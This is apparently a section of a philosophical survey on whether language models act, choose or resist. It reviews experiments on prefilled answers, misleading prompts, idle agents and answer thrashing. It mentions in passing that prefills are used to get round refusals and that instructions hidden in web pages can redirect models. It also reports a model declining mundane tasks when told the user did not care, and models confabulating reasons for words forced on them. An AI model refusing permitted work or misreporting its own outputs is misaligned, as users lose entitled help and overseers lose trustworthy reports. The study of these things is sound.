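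### Autonomy from stimuli and from other agents

Engineers more often describe machines as autonomous than as having a will. *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) observes that "autonomous" can mean anything from a purely reactive system to one that reflects much of human cognition. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) had already argued that autonomy is relational, so one must say what a system is autonomous *from*. It distinguished between autonomy from environmental stimuli and autonomy from other agents.

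A small robot whose two light sensors each drive the wheel on the opposite side will turn towards the brightest lamp. Nobody steers it, but it has no autonomy from stimuli, because the light determines every turn. Castelfranchi (2011) reserves "action" for systems regulated by an internal representation of a goal, which this robot lacks.

A program that plans delivery routes has more autonomy from stimuli than one that responds only to the road ahead. Because it compares whole routes, it can send a van away from its destination to avoid a closed bridge. But the dispatcher sets the destination, so in Castelfranchi's terms the program has some *executive* autonomy, over how to do the job, but little *motivational* autonomy, over which goals to pursue. *Autonomy for AGI* (Castelfranchi, 2012) describes goal autonomy as being guided by one's own internal motives, not just programmed from outside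 to carry out orders.

An act has autonomy from stimuli when the agent resists a cue, but not when a cue triggers the act. A person lacks autonomy from other agents when someone forces, coerces or orders them to act. A person can have either kind without the other. A soldier who marches past a food stall on orders resists the food but still obeys the sergeant, while a hermit who can't leave a bowl of nuts alone is responding to a cue without anyone ordering him to eat.

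Castelfranchi also points out that promises and threats cannot change what someone believes. The charity worker can frighten Elizabeth into paying, but not into believing that the charity is honest.

Language models make the two kinds of autonomy hard to separate, because a user's prompt is a stimulus and often also an order. A prompt is more like a host saying "do have some" than like the sight of the dish. A model that ignores a prompt because of a trained principle shows some independence from the user, but perhaps none from the developer who trained it.

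### Whether sampling is choosing

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. The same request may therefore lead to agreement on one occasion and refusal on another. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variation is not choice, and that nobody should hold such systems morally responsible. His argument has four premises:

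1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard actions as their own.

*Intentionality* is the property of being about something. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about the dog, whether or not anyone else interprets it. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake.

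Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a man who deliberately deceives someone with a man who causes harm during a seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment. But people also blame Aquinas's helmsman, who sinks the ship through inattention, which does not express a commitment either. The premise is more plausible if it requires only that the agent be *capable* of making commitments.

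The second premise depends on what it means for a thought to be meaningful to the one who has it. If this means conscious experience, the argument implicitly makes responsibility depend on consciousness. If it doesn't, Keshet needs some other way to identify intrinsic intentionality. He allows that a physical system might have it but does not say how to tell whether one does.

The third premise is compatible with determinism, since Keshet identifies free will with acting for reasons and owning one's actions. He also describes free will as a capacity to determine one's actions in a way "not reducible to external causation alone". Chrysippus would have accepted that description, because he thought the cylinder rolls partly because of its own shape. A critic who thinks free will requires people to be the ultimate source of their acts would find the description insufficient.

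Keshet's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. He argues that models learn statistical patterns in text, have little contact with what words refer to, and do not endorse what they write. Even a "reasoning" model, which produces intermediate steps and may compare several answers, selects among them by likelihood, consistency or an outside score. In his view, it does not recognise any of them as a reason.

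Randomness does not amount to choice, but its presence doesn't show that no choice takes place. Users can set many language models to always pick the most probable token, which removes the randomness without changing how the model calculates the probabilities. If a model makes choices, it presumably makes them in that calculation. In Schurger's model of Libet's experiment, random fluctuations also determine when a student flexes their wrist, yet nobody would infer that the movement was unintentional.

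Keshet also says that training does not involve sampling, which is true of the first stage, when a model learns to predict existing text. But developers often then train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and the training strengthens the tendencies behind those that earn rewards. After this, the model's outputs no longer depend only on which words usually follow which, though that does not prove that it understands anything.

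His best evidence concerns commitment. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, with no ability to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent as well, but a dieter can remember last month's resolution and feel bound by it. Unless a model has some memory, nothing from one conversation carries over to the next. This is a strong reason to doubt that such a model can make lasting commitments, but a weaker reason to doubt it of systems that keep records of their plans and consult them later.

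### Function, interpretation and role play

Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief or desire because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever the system is made of. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This reply works better against behaviourism than functionalism, because a functionalist can distinguish the two programs for noughts and crosses by what happens inside them, even though they give the same outputs.

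In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin defends a functional account, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet the conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks those that also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can, in a sense, act for reasons. These model-based systems resemble McCarthy's chess programs. By Butlin's standard, the case for agency is weaker for a model trained only to predict text than for one also trained on the results of its actions.

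In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung assesses systems by how goal-directed and autonomous they are, and by how well they can affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. He does not look for a single threshold. The route planner would score higher than the light-following robot on planning, but it might score lower on direct effect, since it may only give a driver directions while the robot moves its own wheels. Such a profile tells readers more about a system than the word "agent" does, but it does not settle how much agency is enough for any particular purpose.

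Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply *interpretationism* to ChatGPT. On this view, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. Keshet regards such interpretations as useful for prediction but not as evidence that the beliefs are real. An interpretationist would reply that whether the beliefs are real is not a further question once the best interpretation is known. The harder problem is that several interpretations may fit equally well. A model that helps users might want to help them, or it might want to produce the kind of answers that were rewarded in training. Both interpretations predict much the same behaviour in ordinary conversations.

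In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. They use the example of twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object at the start and the other tries to guess it. A model in the first role may answer questions without having settled on an object, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

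If a model only plays a character, a refusal may belong to the character and not to the model. The refusal is still real, just as an actor who takes someone's wallet on stage has really taken it. But an actor has a life and motives outside the part, and it is unclear whether a model has anything similar. The distinction between character and model matters less if the same character appears in almost every conversation and users can't talk the model out of it, because "the character refuses" and "the model refuses" then describe the same stable disposition.

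### Dispositions that somebody else put there

Even a stable disposition may not be the system's own. A company chooses a model's principles and trains the model to follow them, which seems to rule out what Castelfranchi calls goal autonomy. If the model then refuses a user's request, it might only be obeying an earlier order. Similarly, Charcot's subjects acted from a disposition someone else had put in them when they stabbed someone with a pasteboard dagger the day after an experimenter told them to.

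The usual reply is that human dispositions come from outside too. Parents, teachers and accidents of birth shape people's characters before they can agree to it. The dieter may be able to refuse the nuts only because his parents taught him restraint. If an outside origin disqualified a disposition, no act of resistance would ever be a person's own.

This reply defeats the argument from origin, but training differs from upbringing in other ways. Training can alter a model's parameters directly, whereas a child can argue with its parents, meet people who disagree with them and give up what it was taught. A model might criticise one of its principles in conversation, but if its parameters stay fixed, the criticism will not change how it behaves in the next one.

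Whether a disposition is an agent's own cannot depend only on whether the agent can revise it. A man who can no longer form lasting memories may be unable to change his character, yet his kindness is still his own. How a disposition fits with everything else in the agent may matter more. The suggestion to stab someone conflicts with most of what Charcot's subject cares about, while the dieter's restraint supports his other aims. A trained principle would more plausibly be the model's own if it shaped many kinds of decision and the model used it to assess its other tendencies. A model with no preference about which of its tendencies prevailed would be like Frankfurt's wanton.

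### An agent that disagrees with itself

Some AI agents already assess their own conclusions. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) asks what should happen when the assessment is unfavourable. An agent is *epistemically akratic* if it believes something while also believing that its evidence does not justify that belief. This is akrasia about belief rather than action.

In Agolli's example, an agent examines some software and correctly reasons that one function has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator cannot find an error in the reasoning but warns that investigations of this kind usually go wrong, which is misleading in this case. In its self-assessment, the agent accepts the warning, but it goes on believing its conclusion. Agolli argues that an agent can become worse at separating good reasoning from bad if this mismatch is fixed with a *veto*, his term for a rule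 that makes the agent drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

He supports this with invented figures for 1,000 conclusions that have drawn a warning, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns one point, keeping an ill-founded one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing. Dropping them all scores 0 and keeping them all scores −800. But if the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 per cent of the well-founded cases and 5 per cent of the others, it can keep only the conclusions with the signal and score 95 − 45 = 50.

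The self-assessment can't use this signal and relies on a separate check of the reasoning.

| Signal present | Check favourable | Well-founded | Ill-founded | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 38 | 1 | Keeps and approves |
| Yes | No | 57 | 44 | Keeps but disapproves |
| No | Yes | 2 | 19 | Drops but approves |
| No | No | 3 | 836 | Drops and disapproves |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the veto changes what the agent does only in the second row, where the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of 101 cases, so imposing the veto would reduce the score from 50 to 37.

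The agent's disapproval still identifies conclusions that deserve another check, so Agolli does not conclude that the agent should ignore it. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 it disapproves of are ill-founded, compared with one of the 39 it approves of. Agolli also describes an auditing agent that believes a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier. Identifiers in that ledger are not unique, so the agent's self-assessment is right to reject the conclusion. This agent has the same conflict as the first one, but it should simply give way to its own criticism.

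In this conflict model, the part that judges is sometimes the less well informed. Plato and Watson hold that the calm judgement ought to govern, but Agolli's example shows that this needs an argument in each case. By keeping its conclusion, the agent resists the evaluator's suggestion but also acts against its own judgement, so an act of resistance can be akratic.

The example shows only what is possible. Agolli admits that no study has yet measured a signal of this kind that tracks sound reasoning, and existing experiments do not show that any current system has the required structure. He also warns that contradictory answers to two different prompts are not akrasia. The conclusion counts as a belief only if it serves as a premise in the agent's later reasoning and guides its actions. The adverse judgement must also affect how the agent reports and checks that conclusion.

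One proposed test checks whether an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment come from separate processes. Researchers would change the internal signal while keeping the warning the same, and see whether the conclusion changed but the self-assessment did not. They would then change the evaluator's record while keeping the signal the same, and see whether the self-assessment changed but the conclusion did not. Finding both results would be better evidence of separate processes than a conflict in what the agent writes.

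### Acting, deserving blame and being conscious

Keshet's conclusion concerns moral responsibility, so a language model could be an agent in a weaker sense even if he is right. Aquinas's lion acts when it hunts the stag, but nobody blames it. McCarthy likewise thought praise and blame require more structure than comparing consequences does, and he was unsure whether all praise or blame of robots is artificial. Keshet holds that designers, deployers, users and institutions remain responsible for these systems, but they could be responsible even if the systems were agents, just as a dog's owner may be responsible for what the dog does.

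Whether a machine acts is a separate question from whether it is conscious. When McCarthy described a machine as conscious of its choices, he meant that it represents them internally, which he thought would be useful for robots. A program could do this without feeling anything, and a person who is completely paralysed can still feel. Evidence that a model compares its options or keeps to a principle under pressure is therefore relevant to whether it acts, but does not show whether it has experiences.

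## Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

Whether a language model counts as an agent depends partly on the criterion for agency and partly on what produces the model's answers, which researchers can test. They have inserted words into models' answers, given models misleading text, left them without a task and altered their internal activity. Some of the results resemble what people do when they are forced to act, respond to a cue or resist. Each of these results also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require agency.

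### Context, training and the next word

A language model works from a *context*, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents supplied, and everything the model has written so far. The model processes the context in a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms what it receives.

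A model's closest equivalents to habits and surroundings are therefore its tendencies from training and its context, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because whatever the model writes immediately becomes part of its context.

### A word put into the model's answer

Users can often write the start of a model's answer, which the model then continues. Some do this to get around a refusal, by making it look as if the model has already agreed. This inserted text, called a *prefill*, is a forced output because the model's computation contributes nothing to it.

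Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell inserted words from their own. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically replied that it was an accident. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in the tests.

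A model could reach this verdict just by rereading the sentence and judging "bread" an unlikely reply. To test whether it also drew on its earlier activations, Lindsey changed them. Lindsey recorded the activations that go with "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations at the sentence, before the inserted reply. The model was then less likely to disown the word, and when it accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

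The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Two controls make the result more convincing. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not reduce the disavowals as much, so the effect depended on the planted concept matching the inserted word. Adding the matching pattern *after* the inserted word, while the model was processing the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed it to some degree.

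So when these models judge whether a word was their own, they rely partly on whether it fits what they were already set to write. This is a sensible way to tell one's own act from an imposed one, but it can fail. When Lindsey planted the concept, the model wrongly claimed a word that had been chosen for it. People make comparable mistakes, as the hypnotised woman did when she gave her own reason for shooting a doctor.

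The simplest explanation is Lindsey's suggestion that a mechanism checks how likely each word was, given the model's earlier predictions. Such a check helps to predict text because it shows whether a passage has been going as expected, and it would also help a model detect prefills. A bank's software does something similar when it flags a payment that does not fit a customer's record, and nobody thinks the software has a sense of its own actions.

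Other tests in the same study suggest the ability is narrow. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that a "thought" might be planted in its activations and asked whether it noticed one. The model reported a planted concept and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been planted. The planted patterns did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, so a general bias towards agreeing cannot explain the result. But when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the planted concept.

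### Paris or New York

A prompt can also influence a model's answer without writing it for the model. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims that contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, they might tell a model that the capital of France is New York and then ask it to name the capital. If it answers "New York", the context has overridden its stored knowledge. If it answers "Paris", it has resisted the suggestion, somewhat like a person who leaves the nuts alone.

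The tests used Meta's Llama-3 70B and Google's Gemma-3 27B, and included only factual questions that the model answered correctly when nothing contradicted it. Some prompts attributed a false claim to the Encyclopaedia Britannica and others to an anonymous Reddit post. Some told the model to trust its own knowledge, and others told it to treat the user as authoritative. One control mentioned a wrong city without offering it as the answer. The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

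Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call both Paris and New York "beliefs", by which they mean only that a representation of each forms inside the model. To measure how strong each one is, they copy the activations from one point in the model's reasoning into a separate run of the same model. There the activations take the place of the "x" in a sentence that begins "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that follows mentions Paris, that point counts towards Paris. They repeat this for every layer and every position in the response:

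dominance of a belief = points from which the model produces its name / all points examined

Suppose 50 of 200 points yield "Paris" and 80 yield "New York". Their dominances are 0.25 and 0.40, so "New York" leads by 0.15.

The changes to the prompt significantly altered these figures, and the dominant belief predicted the final answer. When the researchers directly amplified one of the two representations, the model gave the corresponding answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the experiment. In a further test, models learned from examples to predict how dominant their own beliefs were, often with accuracy well above chance.

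McCarthy's test for a deliberate output requires changing an intention while holding everything else fixed. Amplifying a representation in the model without changing the prompt comes close to this, and is much better evidence than asking the model why it answered as it did.

The simplest explanation is that a model is more likely to write "New York" when its representation of New York is stronger, whether or not it treats New York as the capital of France. Averaging over the whole response reduces the influence of passing mentions, but the method still cannot clearly distinguish believing a claim from strongly representing the name in it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues deliberately used a minimal definition of "belief", based on how a representation guides behaviour. They took their criterion of belief-guided agency from a list of possible indicators of consciousness, but did not claim to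 have tested for consciousness.

A model can represent a word without writing it. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or while not thinking about it. The models' internal pattern for aquariums was stronger when they were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to, but it was above its normal level in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. The difference was much smaller or absent when the prompt merely mentioned the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I don't often think about aquariums".

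In older Claude models, the pattern was still present in the last layer, where it could affect the next word. In Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded by the last layer. The older models are a little like James's account, in which the idea of a movement tends to produce the movement. The newer ones can apparently represent an idea with almost no effect on what they write. Training rewards a model for copying a sentence without adding stray words, so the newer models may have learned to keep representing the idea separate from copying the sentence, without any effort to hold the idea back.

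### Irrelevant suggestions and misplaced orders

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests whether a language model changes its choice of action only when it should. The model must pick one of six actions: option A, option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the case as invalid. The experimenter fixes the correct action beforehand and does not tell the model which one it is. Jia then changes either the decisive information, which should change the model's choice, or something irrelevant, which should not.

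One experiment tested gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max in 1,440 trials. Both models chose correctly every time when given either the full description of a case or only the decisive entry. An irrelevant suggestion in the prompt never misled them. Without the decisive entry, they chose correctly about 3 per cent of the time when given only the surrounding details and 21 per cent when given only which actions were usual.

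Jia also swapped in a decisive entry from a different case. Gpt-5.4-mini followed the misplaced entry in about 96 per cent of trials, and qwen3-max in about 53 per cent. A simple program that checked whether the entry belonged to the case cut both figures to about 3 per cent. The models' success with irrelevant suggestions is therefore weak evidence that they were assessing what they read. They resemble the frontal patient who kept a card reading "ask for the bill" among the steps for changing a tyre because an examiner had included it.

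The simplest explanation is that the decisive entry contained a code for the correct action, so the models only had to copy it. They ignored the irrelevant suggestion because it did not look like the entry they were supposed to use. Jia does not claim to have found agency, and says that "causal" refers to changes an experimenter makes to the prompt, not to a mechanism discovered inside the model.

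The test may still be useful for judging how reliable an agent is. In a larger set of trials, removing the decisive entry reduced the accuracy of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 32B from 99.8 to 3.7 per cent, although the rest of the context and the list of actions stayed the same. Jia also tried to predict whether six models would locate the right file for 300 reports of software faults. A statistical model based on other information scored 0.873 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a measure of how closely each model's choices followed the decisive information raised the score to 0.935.

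Misplaced orders are a practical problem for developers, because someone can hide an instruction in a web page or document that a model is processing for somebody else. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, with varying success. Ignoring one is a plausible example of a resisting act, since the text prompts one act and a principle learned in training supports another. But a model could also succeed by learning to separate its user's orders from those that come from elsewhere, as an email filter sorts messages.

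### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tried to come close to removing the prompt for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each model ran three times, for ten cycles per run. It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who only replied to messages. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote itself a private note, which it received at the start of the next.

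Three patterns appeared in the 18 runs. In seven runs the model set itself a project. OpenAI's o3, for example, spent one run on the behaviour of ant colonies. It proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes with a "negative pheromone", wrote code for it and checked the code for errors, though it could not run it. In four runs the model experimented on itself. In one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its next action would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes instead. It then described the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. In the other seven runs the model wrote philosophical reflections on its own nature.

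The patterns depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider ran each model only three times, with settings that left little randomness in word choice, which would make repeated runs of the same model more alike.

Unlike Laplane's patients, who sat idle when nobody prompted them, these models stayed active, but the experiment still prompted them. Each cycle began with instructions that described the model as an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration", said that it could do what it wanted, and told it that it must "proactively choose what to explore". The models, like Libet's students, had been told to act freely. Their notes then also served as a prompt. Once o3 had written down a plan about ants, each new cycle presented it with that plan.

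Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design rather than real self-awareness. A model trained heavily on technical work will tend to treat an open instruction as a project, and one trained on many conversations about AI and consciousness may turn to those subjects. The results are still evidence about dispositions, since the same vague instruction led different models to do different things. Chrysippus's cylinder and top similarly move in different ways after the same push because their shapes differ.

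### Walking into a wall

A model may also have the information it needs but fail to act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a small maze drawn in text, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing and chose to go left, right, up or down. The main analysis covered 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

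The researchers trained simple programs, called *probes*, to read the model's position and other facts from its activations. They treated the output of the probes as what the model believed. They then inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it usually made. Putting the two together gives the *belief-action gap*:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

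Suppose a probe gives an 80 per cent chance that the model is in cell A and a 20 per cent chance that it is in cell B. Going up is worth 2 from A and nothing from B, so its expected value is 1.6. Going left is worth 1 from either cell. If the model goes left, the gap in expected value between the best move and the one it made is 0.6. A gap of zero means the move was the best one according to the model's estimated beliefs and values, even if it was a bad move in the maze.

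To see what reasoning contributes, the researchers also made the model choose a move before it had written any reasoning.

| Measurement | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| The same, where the probes read the state correctly | 0.514 | 0.288 |
| Uncertainty of the estimated belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Probe places the model within one cell of its true position | 95.5% | 60.8% |
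| Inferred values predict the model's move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to what its estimated beliefs and values recommended. But its position became harder to read from its activations, so the improvement did not come from a clearer representation of its position. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still moved that way. These cases look like akrasia, or like Lhermitte's patients, who used objects even though they remembered being told not to.

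These results could have less interesting explanations. With four possible moves, guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, so estimated values that predict 29 or 45 per cent of moves are a poor guide to what the model "wants", and errors in the estimates may explain part of the gap. The reports that a way was blocked came from separate queries, so by Agolli's standard they are not enough to show akrasia. A probe can also find information that the rest of the model never uses, and a model that makes a move in conflict with such information is not acting against its better judgement.

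In a further 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and recorded which move it favoured. At the last point they checked, it always favoured the move it then made. The moves were therefore not just accidents of sampling, which Keshet distinguishes from choice.

Across those interruptions, the probability of the move that the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The favoured move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the model also explicitly committed to a move in its written reasoning. In almost every case, the favoured move had settled before that statement, usually by more than 500 tokens.

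This recalls Libet's claim about the brain, but the evidence is more direct, because the researchers sampled what the model would do if it had to choose at once. The evidence suggests that much of the later reasoning does not change the decision. The reasoning text can still affect the choice, however. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the transplanted text, while editing its activations gave them only limited control over the action. This contrasts with steering answers about Paris and New York, perhaps because a city's name is easier to amplify than a position in a maze.

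### A model that keeps writing 48

The clearest conflict inside a model comes from its training. AI companies publish *system cards*, documents that describe how they trained and tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a behaviour called *answer thrashing*, in which the model goes back and forth between two answers to a problem.

In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It correctly works out that half of some quantity is 12, so the quantity is 24, but then writes that the area is 48. It writes that it keeps putting 48 by accident. It apologises, gives the answer as 48 again, corrects this to 24, and writes in capitals that it has just typed 48 again. It suggests that a demon has possessed it. Near the end, it writes that it will type 48 because its fingers are possessed. It then repeats the algebra, gets 24, and puts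 48 in the final answer box.

The announcement about its fingers is worded as a decision but reads more like a prediction, similar to the judgment of Stout's soldier that he was about to sneeze.

The cause was a wrong label in the training data. It gave 48 as the correct answer to this problem, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels. Researchers also traced the "48" back through the model's activations to a *feature*, a pattern of activity, which they interpret as a tendency to say "48". This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it began reasoning. A separate tool that describes activations in words produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

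Unlike the dieter's conflict, this one involves no outside temptation. The problem triggers the wrong answer only because of the model's training. A habit, in the narrow sense of a learned link from cue to response, overrides reasoning that is going on at the same time. More time helped people override a practised key press, but more reasoning did not correct the model's answer in this example. The model also repeatedly disowned its answer, which makes the case more like an anarchic hand than utilization behaviour.

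Anthropic also asked instances of Claude Opus 4.6 about thrashing in interviews. One replied that the model's computation was being overridden by something "external to its reasoning". The tendency to write 48 was outside the model's reasoning, but it was still part of the model, so Aristotle would not have called the answer forced. The interviews are weak evidence of anything the model experienced, since some of the instances could read drafts of the system card.

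Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports thrashing in roughly 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and gave the right answer, but occasionally it gave up and returned something empty. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to be common in ordinary use. Wrong labels do not fully explain thrashing, because the model sometimes thrashed over a variable name in a computer program. Memorising any sequence of words may be enough to cause it.

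In 40 cases, the researchers measured patterns of activity that represent emotions. The patterns for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for "calm" and "content" moved in the opposite direction. In Opus 4.6, a feature associated with panic was active during thrashing, but also during many long pieces of reasoning that expressed no distress.

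These measurements show that the model represents concepts of emotion, not that it feels anything. Text full of complaints would be expected to activate these representations. Their activity also rises when a model fails repeatedly, even when there is no conflict between two answers. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get a result from a broken tool, and its representation of "desperate" gradually became more active.

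Thrashing is nevertheless good evidence for a conflict model of this behaviour. One answer comes from a memorised response and the other from algebra carried out in the transcript, so the evidence goes beyond the model's contradictory statements. It would be stronger if suppressing the "say 48" feature made the model write 24. But neither process needs to be an agent. The simplest explanation is that two learned ways of predicting the next token favour different answers, one of them determines the output whenever an answer is due, and the model describes the result in the words people use when they keep making the same mistake.

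### Asking models how motivated they are

None of these experiments shows that a model wants to do anything. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) studied this question as psychologists do with people, by comparing what models report with what they do. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 their motivation to do various tasks. These models were already old by 2026.

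The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88. Coding tasks tended to score high, and repetitive ones such as counting to a billion scored low. When given a choice of two tasks, models were more likely to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate session. Higher ratings were also associated with better work, as judged by another language model. The correlations with overall performance were between 0.33 and 0.41, so the ratings accounted for only about 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in quality.

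Nahum and colleagues then added short passages to the tasks. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings and made a model more likely to choose the task, but such encouragement did not reliably improve the work. Discouragement had a clearer effect. Models avoided a task that the prompt called futile, and they did worse work when the prompt called the effort pointless or the task meaningless.

The researchers conclude that models behave *as if* they had motivation, but do not infer an inner experience. A simpler explanation is that models have learned how people talk about different kinds of work. Task category alone accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and people write about coding with more enthusiasm than about counting. The passage about futility included the words "no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions could interpret as permission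 to do less.

Later evidence about a stronger model gives less reason to rely on self-reports. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, assessed two early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. According to its summary in Anthropic's card, the model was largely consistent about which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks its reports only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It reported preferring creative and complex tasks to concrete and simple ones, but did not choose them more often.

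Eleos also found that the model wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when a user asked for it, but often declined when the prompt added that the user did not care whether the job got done. It did not decline other mundane tasks on the same terms. Like Ryle's test for the yachtsman, the comparison shows what would have stopped the model. It suggests that the model wrote the prose because it was instructed to, not because it was inclined to. The refusals may have an equally plain cause, such as a trained tendency towards sincere writing that takes effect when the instruction no longer outweighs it.
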